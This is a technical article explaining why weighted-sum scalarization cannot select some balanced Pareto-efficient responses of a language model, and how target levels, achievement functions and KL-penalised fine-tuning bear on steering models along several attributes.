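# Steering generative models by target attribute levels or reference points instead of weight vectors

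## Weights, targets and the points a weighted sum cannot select

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in answer to a prompt; a language model is one that produces text. Almost any prompt has many acceptable responses, which differ in qualities that conflict. For example, a fuller answer takes longer to read, and a more cautious one may help less. Steering a model means influencing which compromise it produces, without training a separate model for every user. The user can give two different kinds of instruction, specifying either how much each quality matters or how much of each quality the response should have.

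A user might want an answer that is moderately detailed and moderately short. With weights, the user states how much each attribute matters, perhaps 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for brevity, and the system looks for the response with the highest weighted sum. With targets, the user names the level wanted for each attribute, perhaps 4 out of 10 for both. The two methods are not equivalent, because even with only four possible responses there are cases in which no choice of weights selects the moderate answer.

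### Scores, dominance and the Pareto front

An attribute score measures how much of one quality a response has. It can come from a human rater or from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's ratings, or on their choices between pairs of responses, to predict the score a person would give. With two attributes, each response is a point in the plane, and the attainable set contains every point that the available responses can produce. The same applies to policies, which are rules for choosing actions or words and whose scores are usually averages. Nobody normally has a list of the points in this set. Wierzbicki (1998) points out in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* that one finds them only by trying a decision and computing the result. For a language model, that means generating responses and scoring them.

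One response dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and strictly higher on at least one. A response that no other dominates is efficient, and the Pareto front is the set of efficient points, where raising the score on one attribute always lowers the score on another. The front excludes dominated responses but does not select among the efficient ones. Wierzbicki treats this as an advantage, since people's preferences shift while they are deciding and the front does not have to shift with them. Selecting a response therefore requires another method, and the oldest is linear scalarization, in which the system multiplies each attribute's score by a non-negative importance weight and adds the results. The list of weights is called the weight vector. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, a paper on a conversational interface for optimization software, traces the method to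 work by Lotfi Zadeh in 1963.

A point on the Pareto front is supported if it has the highest weighted sum, or ties for it, under some weight vector, and non-supported otherwise.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A covers everything at great length, C is a single line, and B and D fall in between. The base model (the model before steering) produces them with the probabilities shown. The last three columns give each response's weighted total for three values of w, where w is the weight on detail and 1 − w is the weight on brevity.

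| Response | Detail | Brevity | Probability | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is efficient because A has more detail but less brevity, C has more brevity but less detail, and D is worse than B on both. The Pareto front consists of A, B and C.

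Yet no weights select B. Let the weights be w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Rescaling weights to sum to 1 multiplies every total by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. B's total is 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. A's total is 10w and C's is 10(1 − w). These two add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, and B's total is at least one point below the highest for every w.

Any w above 0.5 selects A, the long answer, and any w below 0.5 selects C, the single line. At exactly 0.5, A and C tie, and the system has to break the tie somehow. No value of w selects B, however finely the user adjusts it, so a user who sets equal weights to get a balanced response still receives one of the two extremes.

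The proof does not use the base probabilities, but they matter for any method that picks among the model's own samples or learns from them. B appears once in ten draws on average, so ten independent draws contain no B about 35% of the time.

An older puzzle has nearly the same numbers. Klimasara and Wierzbicki (2018), in *Examples of Objectified Multiple Criteria Ranking in the Selection of Infrastructural Projects*, retell it as the Korhonen paradox, after the decision theorist Pekka Korhonen. A young man rates three candidates for marriage on two criteria, and they score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 4). A weighted sum will always choose one of the first two. Klimasara and Wierzbicki conclude that nobody should use linear aggregation for serious problems, but the arithmetic shows only that weights cannot select the third candidate, not that the third candidate is the best choice. A user for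 whom a point of detail makes up for a lost point of brevity, at a constant rate and all the way down to zero, should take A or C and loses nothing if B is never selected. The objection to weights applies only to users with other kinds of preference, who are easy to imagine. If an answer is only as good as its weaker attribute, A and C are worth 0, D is worth 3 and B is the best at 4. The user who asked for moderate detail and moderate length sounds much more like this second kind of user.

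### Why the middle drops out

Geometrically, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the total moves the line outwards, so the last point it touches has the highest total. B lies behind the segment from A to C, so A or C is always still ahead of the line when it reaches B. In this example, a middle response can win or tie at some weights only if its two scores add up to at least 10, and B's add up to 8.

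*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the standard reference for the fact that varying the weights reaches all parts of the Pareto set only when the Pareto curve is convex. Das and Dennis gave a geometrical argument for this fact, which they described as already well known. They were minimising their objectives. When higher scores are better, the equivalent condition is that the front bulges outwards, with no dents.

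*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states two textbook theorems about weighted sums. The first is that if every weight is positive, any point that maximises the weighted sum is efficient. A system that uses positive weights therefore never selects D when B is available. This guarantee can fail if a weight is zero. For example, if we add a fifth response at (10, 2) and put all the weight on detail, it ties with A, so the system could select A even though the new response dominates it. The second theorem is the converse, that suitable weights exist for every efficient point, and it holds if the attainable set has no dents once every point worse than one of its members is added. Without that condition, a weighted sum may be unable to select some efficient points.

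Weights can select some supported points only in a tie. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) separates supported points at the corners of the outer boundary from those along its straight edges. A response at (6, 4) would be of the second kind, since it would lie on the segment from A to C. It would score 5 at equal weights, tied with A and C, and would lose at every other setting. It is supported by the definition above, but a user who wanted it would be relying on the tie-break. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that several definitions of "supported" are in use, and itself requires both weights to be strictly positive. A, B and C are classified the same way with or without that requirement.

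### How often this happens

Dents like the one in the four-point example are common wherever the choices are discrete, as they are in a finite list of candidate responses. In integer linear programmes, where the decisions are whole numbers or yes-or-no choices, most efficient solutions may be non-supported, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

A weighted sum can also miss the middle of a smooth front if the front bulges toward worse values. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) generated two fronts from formulas, for two objectives that each run from 0 to 1, with lower being better. He sampled each front at 10,001 points and tried 99 weight settings from 0.01 to 0.99. Every point on the dented front is efficient, but all 99 settings selected one of the two endpoints, for the same reason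 as in the proof about B. The balanced compromise on that front has both objectives at about 0.562, so its weighted sum is 0.562 under any weights, while the lower of the two endpoints' weighted sums is never above 0.5. An achievement function, which is central to reference point methods, selected points across almost all of the same front.

Frommann's other front is convex, so weights can in principle reach all of it, but they still give poor control over which point is selected. The slope of the curve implies that 52 of the 99 weight settings land on an endpoint, leaving 47 for everything in between. Das and Dennis had explained that each weight vector corresponds to a slope of the front, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points only if the slope changes at the right rate.

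*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It uses Deep-Sea-Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine trades fuel against the value of the treasure it brings up. The ten efficient outcomes form a front that curves inward. A comparison method that trained separate policies, each with its own weighting of the two objectives, found only the two extremes. The paper's own method, a single network that takes the wanted outcome as an input, recovered all ten points at its best.

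Papers on language models now treat this limit as well known. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises it against methods that let users set weights when they use the model. *One Model for All* (2026) raises it against the usual multi-objective version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding responses people prefer. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) gives it as one reason to replace weighted training with an evolutionary search that compares whole vectors of scores. All three are right that weights miss any point in a dent, but the theorem does not establish whether a particular model's front has dents or how deep they are. That also depends on what counts as attainable. A model that picks at random between A and C averages 5 on both attributes, even though no single answer it gives is moderate.

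### Naming levels instead

A second drawback of weights is that their effect depends on the scales of the scores. With weights of 0.6 on detail and 0.4 on brevity, A beats C by 6 to 4. If the rater marks brevity out of 20 instead of 10, C's total rises to 8, and the same weights select C, the single line. A target level is easy to convert to the new scale, since 4 out of 10 becomes 8 out of 20. Ceyhan, who works on delivery logistics, lists scales and units among the reasons people find weights hard to interpret, and adds that tuning them can take many expensive runs and still miss what the person wanted.

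A target is the vector of levels a user asks for. One argument for targets is that people find them easier to state than weights. Another, from Wierzbicki, is that a decision-support program should accept simple instructions, such as levels a person can arrive at by intuition, rather than try to outguess its users by modelling their preferences. Ceyhan agrees that levels are often more natural than weights, but reports that people who are not optimization specialists can still find levels unintuitive, and built an interface that takes ordinary sentences for that reason. A user can also easily name levels that no response meets, whereas any weight vector has a best response.

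Three families of methods take targets. Reference point methods, which Wierzbicki dates from 1980, maximize an achievement function that takes the target as an input. The maximum is always efficient, and it improves on the target levels where possible. Return-conditioned policies, such as the network of Reymond and colleagues, are learned rules for choosing actions that take the desired total reward on each objective as an input. Score-conditioned models are generative models that receive the desired attribute scores as an input, usually in the prompt. Closely related models receive a preference direction, a unit vector that some methods treat as weights and others as the desired ratio between the scores.

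Two requests are enough to distinguish these methods. The first is (4, 4), which is feasible because B meets it exactly. A method that cannot return B when given B's own scores as the target offers no improvement over weights in this respect. The second is (10, 10), the best value of each attribute taken separately, called the ideal point. No response comes near it on both attributes, so the choice depends on how shortfall is measured. A and C each meet one level in full and miss the other by 10, while B misses both by 6. A and C are nearest by total shortfall, with 10 against B's 12, which is the same result as equal weights, but B is nearest by largest single shortfall, with 6 against 10. An achievement function specifies the measure in its formula. A network trained on examples has no such formula, and it could not have learned what to do from a correctly scored example because none of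 the four responses scores (10, 10).

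## When mixing responses makes every efficient point reachable by weights

No weight vector selects B when the attainable set contains only the four responses. Most training methods work with a larger set because they score a policy by the average over its responses, which can take values that no single response has.

A model that tosses a fair coin between A and C averages (5, 5), though it never gives a moderate answer. This dominates always giving B, which averages (4, 4), so B is efficient among single responses but not once mixtures are allowed. With equal weights, every mixture of A and C, including (5, 5), ties for the highest weighted sum, so maximizing a weighted sum can now reach every efficient point.

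If the model can mix all four responses in any proportions, the attainable set is the triangle with corners at A, C and D. B lies inside the triangle, and the Pareto front is the edge from A to C.

### Averaging over prompts

A deterministic model, which always gives the same response to the same prompt, can reach the same average. If 100 similar prompts each have the same four possible responses, and the model gives A on 50 of them and C on the other 50, it averages (5, 5). Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 dominates giving B on all 100 prompts. The 101 possible splits give averages spaced evenly along the segment from A to C, which almost closes the dent.

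With identical prompts, all 100 switch together from C (the single line) to A (the long answer) as w passes 0.5. Real prompts differ, so the switch is more gradual. Suppose A's detail score, a, varies evenly from 9 to 11 across the prompts and everything else stays the same. A then beats C once w exceeds 10/(a + 10), which ranges from 0.476 to 0.526. Raising w through that range switches the prompts one at a time, so the weights can select intermediate averages without a tie to break, but they still don't select B on any prompt.

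Language models usually involve both kinds of averaging. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment objective as the weighted rewards, averaged over prompts and over the responses the model samples for each prompt, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The front of average rewards can therefore have no dent even if the front for every prompt has a deep one.

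Whether the average is the right thing to improve depends on the user. For the user who thinks an answer is only as good as its weaker attribute, it matters whether we average before or after valuing the answers. If we value each answer and then average, the coin-tosser is worth 0 and B is worth 4. If we average the scores and then take the weaker one, the coin-tosser is worth 5 and B is still worth 4. Peng, Tian and Fain study the first order, which they call expected scalarized return, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. Weights cannot capture this difference, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums.

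### Why expected returns form a convex set

The coin toss generalises to tasks with many steps, where a policy's expected return is the average total reward it collects on each objective, usually with later rewards discounted. A stochastic policy picks its actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state, while a deterministic one always takes the same action there. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with finitely many states and actions, the expected returns of stochastic policies form a convex set, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. Convexity is easy to see when an agent picks one of two policies at random at the start and keeps to it. But researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set had an irregular shape for policies that randomise afresh at every step.

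One of the two proofs uses the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. Discounted visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear equations, so a blend of two valid sets of frequencies is also valid. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the returns blend in the same proportions as the frequencies.

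Every efficient vector of expected returns therefore maximises some weighted sum, so there are no non-supported points. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, describe the attainable set as a flat-sided solid whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. With two objectives, the front runs in straight lines between neighbouring corners. The edge from A to C is the simplest case.

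Almost every point between the corners requires a stochastic policy, so a rule that allows only deterministic policies can leave dents in the front. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons for such a rule, namely safety, accountability and interpretability. It also notes that a stochastic policy may be better on average and still have catastrophic outcomes. Its algorithm, IPRO, can search fronts with dents. The gaps a deterministic rule leaves depend on how many separate decisions go into the average. With 100 prompts, they are a tenth of a point in each score, while with one prompt the whole dent remains.

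Even where stochastic policies are allowed, weights can be hard to use. Lu and colleagues observe that almost every weight vector selects a corner of the front, and that most learning algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies anyway. If a weight vector exactly matches the slope of an edge, all the policies on that edge tie, and the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. They fix this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The extra term rounds the front, so each weight vector has exactly one best point and a small change in the weights moves that point only a little. The term also changes the problem, and the largest amount they tried lowered final performance on a simulated hopping robot.

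### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning a language model usually includes a term with the same rounding effect. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty is β times the divergence of the tuned model from the base model. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the tuned policy gives response y, π₀(y) the base model's probability, r(y) the vector of attribute scores and w the weight vector. The objective is

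J(π) = Σ π(y) w·r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Taking logarithms gives w·r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give the same formula for a single prompt. They also show that in many-step problems, if the policy keeps visiting every state, each weight vector has one solution and varying the weights covers the whole front. Their front consists of penalised scores (each attribute's average minus the KL penalty), so its points need not be efficient in the raw scores.

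With equal weights and β = 1, the formula multiplies the base probabilities of A and C by e⁵, that of B by e⁴ and that of D by e³, and rescales them to sum to 1. The table gives the results for equal weights and for three other values of w, the weight on detail.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average detail | Average brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 4.70 | 4.70 |
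| w = 0.5 | 47.0% | 4.3% | 47.0% | 1.6% | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| w = 0.55 | 69.2% | 3.9% | 25.5% | 1.4% | 7.12 | 2.74 |
| w = 0.6 | 84.6% | 2.9% | 11.5% | 1.1% | 8.61 | 1.29 |
| w = 0.7 | 96.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.72 | 0.24 |

B keeps some probability because an exponential is never zero. Dropping B and D would raise both averages to 5 but incur a penalty of 0.22, for a net of 4.78. The optimal policy averages 4.92 with a penalty of 0.09, for a net of 4.84. Always giving B would incur a penalty of 2.30, for a net of 1.70.

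But tuning can never raise B's probability by the largest factor. The ratio of tuned to base probability is exp(w·r(y)/β)/Z, so responses with higher weighted totals have higher ratios. B's total is at least one point below the highest at every w, so its ratio is at most e^(−1/β) times the largest ratio, or 0.37 times at β = 1. B could still be the most common answer if the base model already gave it most of the probability. In this example, though, tuning always lowers B's probability, because a response gains probability only if its total exceeds β log Z, which is never below the base model's average total. That average is 4.7 at every w, and B's total is 4.

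A smaller β reduces B's share further. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that a policy with a small penalty concentrates on the responses with the highest weighted reward. At β = 0.2 and equal weights, B's share is below 0.1%, and A and C have almost exactly half each. The split is even only because the base model gave A and C equal probability. If it had favoured A over C by three to one, the tuned policy would too.

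Tuning at equal weights and β = 1 raises both average scores but makes the answers worse for the user who judges each answer by its weaker attribute. Their average value to that user falls from 0.7 to 0.22. The base model's 0.7 comes from the one answer in five that is B or D.

The table also shows that the effect of changing w is uneven. Moving w from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 3.7 points of average detail, while moving it from 0.7 to 1 adds less than 0.3. In the formula that Jiang and colleagues derive for a single prompt, how fast the policy moves along the front as w changes depends mainly on the variance of the difference between the two scores across the policy's answers. In this example, that variance is about 94 at w = 0.5 and about 8 at w = 0.7.

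### What a trained network can reach

All of this assumes that training can produce any policy. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some policies, and may be unable to represent a blend of two of them. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved this for two-layer linear networks with too few hidden units for the number of tasks. The attainable set is then generally not convex, and weights miss balanced points on the front. They also trained such networks to predict the forces in three robot joints, using 100,000 random weight vectors. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, while two methods that do not fix the weights in advance found balanced solutions. They propose the coin toss as a remedy, since choosing at random between two networks makes the set convex. They left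 open whether the analysis extends to non-linear networks.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Panacea* that, for language models, weights recover the entire front if the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and training reaches the maximum for every weight vector. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and no network can represent every distribution over them. The KL-penalised solution requires much less, since the network only has to represent reweighted versions of the base model, but how closely a given network can do this has to be tested. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) show in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that when no setting of the parameters represents all the best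 policies, the result depends on how often each weight vector comes up in training. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a different guarantee, which assumes a convex target set and exact best responses, does not carry over directly to production alignment, which tunes a non-convex neural policy with an approximate value function.

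Experiments with language models do find gaps, though the cause is less clear than some papers suggest. *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that competing methods covered only a limited part of the front on a helpful-assistant task, and attributes this to their reliance on linear scalarization. An ideal KL-penalised policy has no such limit, so incomplete training or badly spaced weights could also explain the gaps. Jiang and colleagues have some evidence that spacing matters. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, scoring the summaries for quality and faithfulness. Choosing the weights by measured distance along the front, instead of at equal intervals, reduced the relative variation in distance between neighbouring points from 0.65 to 0.30. They still used weighted sums, but they tested only one small model on one task, so the result may not hold for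 others. In *AMOR* (2025), Alegre, Serifi and colleagues train with weights alone and say that the front is typically convex in continuous robot control.

### Where targets have most to add

Anyone who claims that a target method reaches points that weights miss should first state what they are averaging. If the user cares about averages over many answers, and the policy can randomise or spread its choices over many prompts, weights can in principle reach every efficient point. A target may still save the user from searching for the right value of w between 0.5 and 0.6.

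Target methods help most when each output must be balanced, as when one reader gets one answer, or when the policy must be deterministic and makes too few decisions for averaging to fill in the non-convex parts of the front. Tests of these methods should therefore check individual outputs as well as averages. A model that is given the target (4, 4) and alternates between A and C averages (5, 5), which is above the target on both attributes, but each answer falls 4 points short on one of them.

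## Reference points and achievement functions

The obvious way to use a target is to return the response closest to it. This is called goal programming, and *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) traces it to the operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper in 1961. The user sets a goal for each attribute, and the program minimises the deviations from those goals. Charnes and Cooper used a weighted sum of the deviations, while other versions use the Euclidean distance or the largest single deviation.

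### Where goal programming stops

If the user asks for (3, 3), all of these versions return D because its distance from the goal is zero, even though B scores a point higher on both attributes.

Setting an unreachable goal does not always help. No response scores at least 1.5 for detail and 5 for brevity, yet minimising the Euclidean distance to (1.5, 5) still returns D, which is 2.5 away, rather than B, which is about 2.7 away. B is closer to the brevity target but is penalised for exceeding the detail target. Ogryczak and Lahoda give a linear problem in which the same fault can occur under every usual distance measure.

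Wierzbicki's explanation for the fault is that a function can guarantee an efficient result only if it improves whenever any attribute improves, which distance to a goal does not always do. If the goal for detail is 3, improving detail from 2 to 3 shortens the distance, but improving it from 3 to 4 lengthens the distance again.

Wierzbicki describes two repairs. The first allows only goals well beyond the attainable set, so that every improvement is also a step towards the goal. Milan Zeleny proposed this in 1976 as the displaced ideal. It works for any shape of attainable set, but Wierzbicki objects that goals lose their appeal if people may only set unrealistic ones. He prefers the second repair, which leaves users free to choose their goals and changes the definition of "close".

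### Coming close or better

Wierzbicki's rule, "coming close or better", covers three cases. If no available outcome meets the reference point, the program should return an efficient outcome that is about equally close to it on every attribute. If the reference point is itself an efficient outcome, the program should return that point. If outcomes better than the reference point are available, the program should return one that improves on it by about the same amount on every attribute. Goal programming handles the first two cases more or less correctly but fails on the third. In the four-response example, the reference points (6, 6), (4, 4) and (3, 3) illustrate the three cases in order, and B is the right answer in each.

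The third case also departs from the economist Herbert Simon's 1950s theory of satisficing. Simon held that people form aspiration levels from experience and stop searching when they find a decision that meets them, rather than maximising anything. The textbook chapter *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency* (Jones and Tamiz, 2010) calls this the main philosophy underlying goal programming. On that view, returning D to someone who asked for (3, 3) faithfully models how people behave.

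Wierzbicki accepts that satisficing describes how people decide but sees no reason for software to imitate it. In his alternative, quasi-satisficing, the program keeps optimising after it has met the user's levels. Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, imagines a boss who sets levels and a staff who work out the plan. The staff may decide how to use a surplus or share out a shortfall, but if the boss's levels are attainable with nothing to spare, they must offer a plan that matches those levels exactly. The boss can therefore get any efficient plan by setting its levels, even if the staff would have preferred another.

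### The achievement function

An achievement function puts the staff's job into a formula. For a response with scores qᵢ and a reference point with levels rᵢ, Wierzbicki's prototype is

s(q, r) = minᵢ (qᵢ − rᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (qᵢ − rᵢ),

and the program picks the response with the highest value. Each difference qᵢ − rᵢ is positive if the response exceeds the level and negative if it falls short. The first term is the worst of these differences, so the program works on whichever attribute is furthest behind. The second term adds up all the differences and multiplies the total by a small positive number ε, which gives a little credit for improvements elsewhere. Unlike a distance, the formula never takes an absolute value, so extra detail never counts against a response.

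With ε = 0.01, the four responses get these values:

| Reference point | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | D (3, 3) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −2.96 | 1.02 | −2.96 | 0 | B |
| (4, 4) | −3.98 | 0 | −3.98 | −1.02 | B |
| (6, 6) | −6.02 | −2.04 | −6.02 | −3.06 | B |
| (9, 1) | −1.00 | −5.02 | −9.00 | −6.04 | A |
| (10, 10) | −10.10 | −6.12 | −10.10 | −7.14 | B |

For (3, 3), B exceeds both levels by 1, so its value is 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.02. For (9, 1), A has one point more detail than requested and one point less brevity. Its worst difference is −1 and its differences sum to 0, so its value is −1. B scores lower because it falls 5 points short on detail. Four of these five reference points select B, although no weight vector does.

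The sign of the highest value indicates whether the request was realistic. A negative maximum proves that no response meets the reference point, since a response that met it would score at least 0. A positive maximum doesn't quite prove that some response meets it, because a response that falls just short can also score above 0. With the reference point (5, 0.04), A scores 0.0096 even though its brevity is 0, because its 5 points of extra detail, multiplied by ε, outweigh the shortfall in brevity. In *On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions*, De Castro formally proves properties that he says earlier papers had only quoted. One of them implies that any continuous achievement function that always ranks a dominating point higher must also give positive values to some points just short of the reference point.

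### Why the minimum needs help

Without the second term, the program could return a response that another one dominates. For example, if a user asks for (10, 0), A matches both levels, while the fifth response from the first section, at (10, 2), matches the level for detail and exceeds the one for brevity. The worst difference is 0 for both, so the minimum cannot separate them, although the fifth response is better. With the second term, the fifth response scores 0.02 and A scores 0.

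A is then weakly efficient, meaning no other response beats it on every attribute. One response does beat it on brevity and ties with it on detail. Such ties are common in linear and discrete problems, and Wierzbicki advises using the minimum alone "with extreme care, if at all".

The size of ε sets a limit on the trade-offs that the program will turn down. Suppose the user puts the reference point exactly on an efficient response, which then scores 0. A rival gains g points on one attribute and loses l on the other. Its value is −l + ε(g − l), which is positive only if

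g / l > 1 + 1/ε.

Wierzbicki calls the right-hand side M. At ε = 0.01, M is 101, so an alternative replaces the current choice only if it gains more than 101 points on one attribute for each point it loses on the other.

An efficient outcome is properly efficient if the trade-offs available from it are bounded. If that bound is below M, placing the reference point at the outcome makes the program return it. The proof needs only pairwise comparisons between the outcome and its alternatives, with no assumption about the shape of the attainable set, so the guarantee also holds for nonconvex sets and finite lists. Weighted sums lack this guarantee. For B, the best available trade is switching to A, which gains 6 points of detail for a loss of 4 points of brevity, a ratio of 1.5 and well below 101.

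When the user asks for (4, 4), B scores best for any ε below 2. At ε = 2, A and C tie with B, and above 2 they score better. As ε grows, the second term dominates the first and the function approaches a weighted sum with equal weights, which fails to select B for the same reason as before.

A small ε still leaves out a few efficient outcomes. Suppose there were another response at (6, 9.95). C would remain efficient because it is slightly shorter, but a user who asked for exactly (0, 10) would get the new response, which has 6 more points of detail and only 0.05 less brevity. Wierzbicki doesn't regard this as a loss, because decision makers rarely mind giving up a little of one objective for a large gain on another. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, no efficient response is left out at ε = 0.01, since no trade-off between two efficient responses can exceed 10 to 1.

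All this assumes the program can search the whole attainable set. If it only ranks ten samples from the base model, it cannot return a B in the 35% of cases where none of the ten is a B, whatever reference point the user chooses.

### What the reference point controls

In the four-response example, the choice depends only on the gap between the two levels. Comparing the formulas for A and B shows that A wins when the level for detail exceeds the level for brevity by more than 4 − 2ε, or 3.98 points. C wins if the gap is that large in the other direction, and B wins in between. The gap is zero for (3, 3), (6, 6) and (10, 10), so B wins for all three.

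Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, restate the general result, which they credit to work by Luque and others in 2015. Adding the same amount to every level in the prototype formula changes all the values equally, so the ranking stays the same. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between the levels, not their overall height. Someone who raises every level by two points in the hope of a better answer will get the same answer, with a lower value for how well the program met the levels.

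So with two attributes the prototype has one effective setting, the gap, just as a weighted sum has one, the ratio of the weights. But points with equal values of the achievement function lie on an L-shaped line instead of a straight one, and the corner of the L, which ε opens very slightly, fits into the dent.

### Aspiration and reservation levels

A single level per attribute cannot express how badly the user wants it. One user may hope for 8 points of detail but be content with 3, while another needs at least 7. Wierzbicki therefore allows two levels. The aspiration level, a, is one that would be good to reach, and the reservation level, b, is one that the response should reach if at all possible. If an attribute runs from lo to up and higher is better, this function converts a score q into a degree of achievement:

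| Score | Degree of achievement |
|---|---|
| q at or below b | β(q − b)/(b − lo) |
| q between b and a | (q − b)/(a − b) |
| q at or above a | 1 + α(q − a)/(up − a) |

The result is 0 at the reservation level, 1 at the aspiration level, and linear in between. The positive numbers α and β set the slopes outside that range. Wierzbicki chooses them so that the line is steepest below the reservation level and flattest above the aspiration level. The program then applies the prototype formula to these degrees instead of the raw differences, rescaled so that 0 and 1 still mark the reservation and aspiration levels.

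Suppose a user sets aspiration levels of 8 points for detail and 5 for brevity, and reservation levels of 3 and 2. With α = 0.2 and β = 1, B's 4 points of detail are a fifth of the way from reservation to aspiration and its 4 points of brevity are two thirds of the way, so its worst degree is 0.2. D's worst degree is 0, because it only just reaches the reservation level for detail. A and C each have a degree of 1.2 on one attribute and −1 on the other. The program returns B. Its worst degree is between 0 and 1, which means that the response meets both reservation levels but falls short of at least one aspiration level.

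The formula needs a range for each attribute, usually taken from two points. The ideal point, which Wierzbicki also calls the utopia point, is (10, 10). The nadir point combines the worst value of each attribute on the Pareto front. Here it is (0, 0), because C has no detail and A has no brevity. Only efficient responses count, so a rambling answer that left out half the facts would not lower the nadir.

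Finding the ideal point takes one maximisation per attribute, but the nadir is harder to find because it depends on the whole front. A common shortcut is to maximise each attribute in turn and take the worst value of each attribute among the resulting responses. This is exact for two attributes, provided ties go to the efficient response, but it can fail for three. If the available responses score (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5), (5, 5, 10) and (8, 8, 1), the maximisations find the first three and put the nadir for the third attribute at 5. The true value is 1, because the fourth response is also efficient. Wierzbicki suggests widening the estimated range somewhat to allow for this. In *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*, Luque, Ruiz and colleagues mention the option of asking the decision maker for the worst values worth considering.

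### When a middle level is best

So far we have assumed that more of every attribute is better. This is true of accuracy but not of length, since a user who wants about 150 words does not want 20 or 400. Wierzbicki calls attributes like length stabilised and gives each one two pairs of levels. For length, the lower pair might be a reservation level of 100 words and an aspiration level of 130, and the upper pair an aspiration level of 170 and a reservation level of 250. The degree of achievement then rises from 0 at 100 words to 1 at 130, stays at 1 until 170, and falls back to 0 at 250. Answers of 115 and 210 words both get 0.5.

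Stabilised attributes also change what efficiency means. Moving in either direction away from the wanted level is not an improvement, so one response dominates another only if they are equal on that attribute. If every attribute is stabilised, an achievement function can simply measure distance from the target, and goal programming is then the right method.

This affects the answer to (3, 3). Someone who means "at least 3 on both" should get B, while someone who means "exactly 3 on both" should get D. Both requests use the same numbers, so the system needs a specification of each attribute's type to interpret them.

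### Sharing out a shortfall

When no response meets the target, the minimum implies a view of fairness in which no surplus on one attribute makes up for a shortfall on another. Luque and colleagues offer a range of alternatives. If the target is out of reach, their method counts surpluses as zero, raises each shortfall to a power p, adds up the results and picks the response with the lowest sum. At p = 1 the sum is the total shortfall, and as p increases, the largest shortfall matters more.

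For the request (10, 10), total shortfall (p = 1) favours A and C, as in the first section. Above a p of about 1.36, the method favours B instead. At p = 2, for example, the sum of squared shortfalls is 72 for B and 100 for A and C. For the request (4, 4), the choice of p makes no difference, because the method considers only responses that meet the target if there are any, and only B does. Luque and colleagues show that efficient points in dents remain reachable, so a user who asks for one exactly can get it whatever the value of p. The choice of p affects only what the user gets after an unrealistic request.

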